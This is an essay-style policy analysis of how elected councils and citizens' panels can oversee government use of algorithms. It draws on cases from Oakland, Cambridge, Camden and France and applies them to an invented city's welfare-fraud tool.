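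The scale suits a company better than a city because it starts from an authority that nobody can meaningfully check. An elected council is already democratic, so moving from L2 to L3 would shift power from people whom residents can vote out to a few dozen panel members whom they can't. The scale also reaches automatic triggers only after binding decisions, but a city could promise to convene a panel before every major new AI system and still treat the panel's conclusions as advice. Residents might gain more from that than from a panel with binding power that officials convene only when it suits them.

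### Green's two-stage proposal

Green would let an agency use an algorithm only after the agency justifies it in a written report and the public or a democratically accountable body approves that report. He calls this institutional oversight because it makes the agency's leaders answer for adopting the algorithm instead of leaving the caseworker to take the blame.

In the report, the agency first considers whether the use of AI crosses a red line, as many critics think predictive policing does. It then considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake. Software can do most of the decision-making if little discretion is needed and the algorithm is trustworthy, but people should decide alone if a lot of discretion is needed and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may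 add the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps them.

The city's tool is at best a mixed case, because estimating which claims are wrongful is largely prediction, but deciding whether to stop somebody's rent money requires discretion. Green would therefore expect the city to test whether caseworkers make better decisions with the tool than without it. He suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and harm nobody, and then repeating them with caseworkers. If the city went ahead, it would have to keep monitoring how staff used the tool, for example by checking whether they overruled it more often for some racial groups than for others.

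Green acknowledges that what counts as an improvement depends on the purpose of the decision. Setting A looks better if the welfare office defines improvement as finding more fraud, while setting B looks better if the office defines it as sparing honest people. The office would make that value choice while writing its report, before the public had seen anything. So a panel would be most useful before the first stage, when it could still define what the experiments should measure. Green adds in a footnote that the public should ideally help decide which uses of algorithms are worth exploring.

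For the second stage, his local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Departments must publish reports on how they will use it, what effects it will have and how they will govern it. The council discusses these reports at a public meeting, then approves or rejects the request.

Council approval gives the decision to accountable people, and public comment lets anyone speak, but neither is public deliberation among citizens. As in a written consultation, the speakers choose to take part and don't have to answer one another, so the council doesn't learn what a cross-section of residents would think after studying the tool for several days. The city could combine council approval with deliberation by attaching a citizens' panel's conclusions to the report the council votes on.

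Requiring approval can also affect what departments ask for. The campaign group Restore the Fourth reports in *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* that police in Somerville, next to Cambridge, withdrew requests for number-plate readers and video-analysis software after councillors pushed back. It also says that the prospect of an ordinance stopped a partnership between the Cambridge police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company. A campaign group has reason to report only its successes, but this effect is plausible, because a department that expects awkward questions may decide that a tool isn't worth the trouble.

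### Oakland's advisers and the council that overruled them

In Oakland, California, an advisory body helps the council decide whether and how city agencies may use surveillance technology. EFF, an American digital rights group that supports such laws, argues that many elected officials lack the technical proficiency to judge these systems without help. An agency that wants a new surveillance technology must first get a recommendation from the Privacy Advisory Commission, then the council's approval of a policy for using it, a local reporter explained in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). The agency must then report every year on what it did with the technology. The commission reviews the report and advises the council to let the use continue, end it or change the policy.

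The commission has nine seats, for representatives of the seven council districts, the city at large and the mayor. It has the same advisory authority as most citizens' panels, but it isn't one because the city doesn't fill the seats by lottery.

In October 2025 the commission voted 4 to 2 against a police plan for Flock Safety cameras. The $2.25 million plan covered 290 number-plate readers, 40 new movable cameras and a link to privately owned ones. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that a council committee then split 2 to 2 and people expected the police to return with an amended plan, but another committee sent the proposal to the full council instead. In December, after 145 members of the public had spoken, the council approved it 7 to 1.

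Before the vote, two councillors added safeguards against sharing data with agencies outside California and required five independent audits over the two-year contract. One of them had opposed the plan in committee but now voted for it. The amendments partly met the commission's privacy objections, although activists and many speakers had raised the same concern. Amsterdam's Participation Council had a similar experience when the city removed some variables from Smart Check but continued the project. In both cities, officials accepted conditions on a system more readily than advice to reject it.

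Oakland's council was entitled to disagree with its advisers, and it did so openly, so residents can find out who voted for the cameras. One supporter, Janani Ramachandran, said she had been a sceptic but that "we really need this". Residents would have had less accountability if officials had shelved the commission's advice.

But the safeguards depended on a contract that nobody had signed by late August 2026, so the two-year term for the audits had not begun. The reporter interviewed by the Oakland Review of Books did not know why the contract was unsigned, and thought the police were probably using the existing cameras under an agreement with the state's highway patrol. Those cameras recorded number plates more than half a billion times in 2025. The council in the invented city should therefore put the panel's ceiling into a policy with its own starting date instead of relying only on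 a future contract.

The commission's yearly reviews also depend on what the police record. Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2025) contains the police report on CrimeTracer, a search engine for police records. Officers ran 204,750 searches with it in 2024. The department reported no complaints and no known misuse, but it had not done an internal audit, which might have found misuse. The ordinance requires the department to identify the race of each person subject to a technology's use, unless the commission waives this. The department asked for a waiver because it would have had to examine tens of thousands of searches individually.

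Draft minutes from April 2026, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026), show members voting for a favourable recommendation on another police tool. The commission's vote against the Flock plan is therefore more informative than it would be if the commission opposed every such tool.

Residents can sometimes also enforce these rules by suing. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, compared 14 local surveillance laws and found that eight gave citizens a limited right to sue. In November 2025 the commission's former chair, Brian Hofer, sued Oakland over its police department's data practices, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025).

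### The French climate convention

President Macron promised the 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, chosen by lottery, that he would send their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or turn them directly into regulations. In June 2020 they gave him 149 proposals. He immediately set aside three, and his government reworked many others.

The members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in less than four hours. The Climate and Resilience Act of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared many more routes. The government could count this proposal as adopted, while a member could reasonably count it as rejected, so published adoption rates mean little unless someone compares each proposal with the final rule. When the members met again in February 2021, they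 rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Members are not neutral judges of their own proposals, and a parliament has good reasons to amend what it receives. But the president had promised something he could not deliver alone, since parliament was free to change any bill he sent it. In the Democracy Levels framework, one test is whether an authority has the technical and legal ability to bind itself. The invented city's welfare office would fail that test if it promised to adopt whatever the panel decided, because the council could overrule the office.

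### Camden's resident panels

Camden, a London borough, kept the principles written by a residents' panel but did not keep the panel. In October 2021 the council asked a group of residents, recruited to match the borough's population, to write its Data Charter. Camden Council's *Developing the Data Charter* describes three days of sessions with council staff and outside speakers. The charity Involve, which helped run the process, had also arranged interviews with 42 other residents so the panel would hear a wider range of views.

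Camden Council promised to hold a resident panel every year to check that its projects met the principles of its data charter, according to *Camden publishes Data Charter promising safer and ethical use of data*. A second panel, with new members, met in January 2023 and added a principle on clear and accessible information.

Camden Council then undertook, in *Our commitments to the Data Charter*, to replace resident panels with "less formal engagement events" by May 2024. Its motive was reasonable, since Socitm's *Data charter and AI technologies* reports that the council's published case studies had drawn little feedback and that the council wanted to reach more disabled people, older people and people who don't speak English.

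Anyone can book a free ticket to Camden Council's new events, *Camden Talks Data*. Council staff and data professionals now sit on "the panel" and present a project, and residents work in groups to decide what to ask them. Residents can learn a good deal this way, but they don't represent the borough or write recommendations. The most recent event before the council's February 2026 report on AI took place in July 2025, with about fifteen people who use adult social care.

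The council kept one stronger promise, to hold a resident panel before deciding to implement any technology that it does not already use. Generative AI is an obvious test of this promise. *Camden's Generative AI Pilot Programme* describes trials of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and other tools, in six-month cycles with 100 to 200 participants each. The council is exploring 75 uses, including giving information to call handlers and identifying themes in public consultations.

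The council's description of the programme mentions privacy assessments, risk assessments and staff training, but no resident panel on generative AI. Camden Council's report to councillors, *The Council’s approach to the future use of Artificial Intelligence technology* (2026), covers ethical safeguards and engagement with residents but doesn't mention a panel either. The council may have held one without recording it in these documents, but they contain no evidence that it kept its promise.

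Camden could reply that a pilot is only a test, so the council has not yet decided to implement anything. This fits the wording of the promise but weakens its purpose. After several cycles, staff will have built their work around the tools, and a panel that objects will be asking the council to take them away. A promise like Camden's should require the panel to meet before the first trial with real residents' data or real services.

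The council was still willing to convene residents when it wanted ideas, but it no longer had the yearly check on its own use of data. Fitzrovia News' *Camden Council wants to use AI to help shape decisions* (2025) reports that the council planned that year to have 100 representative residents explore ideas for adult social care, with AI platforms helping to find points of consensus.

### Standing and one-off panels

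A panel that disbands after four days cannot notice that officials have dropped a promise. This is one of the best arguments for a standing panel, which meets repeatedly.

The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) calls on the UK government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The proposal came from a one-day event in March 2026 with 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They wanted a lasting, properly funded process in which the people most affected by AI, including children, would help shape decisions. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* supports the proposal with a 2025 survey in which 60 percent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

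The survey shows dissatisfaction, but not whether a standing assembly would resolve it. The event is also weak evidence of what the public wants, because most of the groups invited already had a professional interest in the subject. The university, which wrote the final recommendations, names itself as the assembly's institutional partner. It has the expertise, but a government that likes the idea should choose the organiser through an open competition.

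Oakland's commission, though its membership is unlike that of a citizens' assembly, gives some idea of what a permanent body adds. Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commissions Agenda* (2026) records that in June 2026 the commission reviewed the police's annual report on number-plate readers, six months after the council had overruled it on the same technology. A panel convened only for the Flock decision would have disbanded by then. Permanence also has drawbacks. Two of the nine seats were empty in November 2025. People who serve for years also get to know the officials and the jargon, and may come to see the tools as insiders do, so the longer they serve, the less they can claim to show what ordinary residents would think.

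The invented city could give the two kinds of panel different jobs. A standing group of perhaps 12 residents, a third replaced by lottery each year, would receive the quarterly reports, check whether the office had kept its promises and decide when a new panel was needed. A larger panel, newly drawn each time, would make the value choices, such as the ceiling. The standing group would be too small to represent the city, but it doesn't need to be representative to check whether a report was published.

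The city should establish the standing group in an ordinance. A law requires Oakland's police to bring their annual reports to the commission. Camden's annual panel depended on a list of commitments that the council could rewrite, and Amsterdam's council voted to abolish its Participation Council. Councillors could also repeal an ordinance, but they would have to do it in public.

### Participation-washing

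An organisation may benefit more from consulting people than those people do. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns against this "participation-washing". It distinguishes three things that organisations call participation. People may do work that improves an AI system, such as labelling images, often for little or no pay. They may be consultants whose opinions the designers are free to ignore. Or they may have a lasting relationship with the designers in which they share power. Because all three are called participation, an organisation that offers only work or consultation can take credit for sharing power.

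Camden's description of its generative AI programme could unintentionally mislead readers. It opens with promises from a charter that residents helped to write. Those residents agreed to general principles on data, but a reader could easily conclude that they had also approved the use of ChatGPT. The council's report to councillors lists several outside bodies, including the United Nations, that have praised the charter as good practice. They were praising a process with resident panels, which the council has since replaced.

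Sloane and colleagues wanted organisations to recognise participation as work and to build longer relationships with the people involved. Paying participants is easier than building those relationships, and many panels already do it. But payment doesn't give participants influence, so the city also needs other safeguards.

The most useful step is to state in the invitation letter how much authority the panel will have. If the city promises only to reply to the recommendations, a resident could decide whether that is worth four days of her time, and she could hold the city to its promise later. Outsiders can use the Democracy Levels framework to show that an organisation which advertises shared power is really at L1. The city should also publish a table that lists each recommendation in the panel's own words, the city's answer, the rule it adopted and the date the rule took effect. Anyone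 could then see that the four hours in the panel's recommendation had become two and a half in the city's rule. Finally, officials should cite a panel's support only for the things its members discussed.

These safeguards may lead a city to hold no panel, because it would have to state its terms openly. But residents would at least know that officials had made the decision, whereas a panel without influence can make an official decision look like the public's.

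### Who may revise the values, and when

The ceiling will eventually need revising. Fraud may become rarer, the software may improve, and residents may change their minds. The people who set the ceiling have no special right to keep it in place, since they spoke only for the residents at the time.

Camden's second panel is a good model for revising principles. LOTI's *How ordinary residents are creating Camden Council’s Data Charter* describes how residents spent three weekends reflecting on a charter that others had written a year earlier and looking for ways to improve it. New members have no attachment to the old wording, but they also don't know why the first panel chose it, so they need that panel's published reasons and the arguments it rejected.

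Residents in Camden, however, could revise only the principles. The council revised its own commitments, which included the right to an annual panel. A city that lets residents amend the values should use the same procedure for the promises that put those values into practice, or at least require a recorded council vote to withdraw a promise.

There also need to be rules about when a new panel can be called, because otherwise whoever calls them could keep doing so until one reached the result they wanted. Even if 60 percent of residents would prefer setting B after deliberating, a random panel of 24 has about a one in five chance of lacking a majority for it. If the welfare office could convene three such panels and choose which result to use, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one without that majority.

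The city should therefore decide in advance what will trigger a review. One trigger could be a date, as in the Liverpool charter, which is reviewed every two years. The Democracy Levels framework likewise allows a decision to bind for two years or until a stated condition is met. For the fraud tool, the conditions might include a new supplier, a retrained model, a relevant court ruling, or a fall in fraud large enough to push setting B over the ceiling. The welfare office could report that one of these had occurred, but the standing group would decide whether to convene a panel.

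Between reviews, the council could still act on new evidence. If it learned that families were losing their homes during investigations, it should be able to keep payments going without waiting for a panel. If it wanted to raise the ceiling and investigate more honest people, it would need the same recorded vote and published reasons as if it had rejected the ceiling originally.
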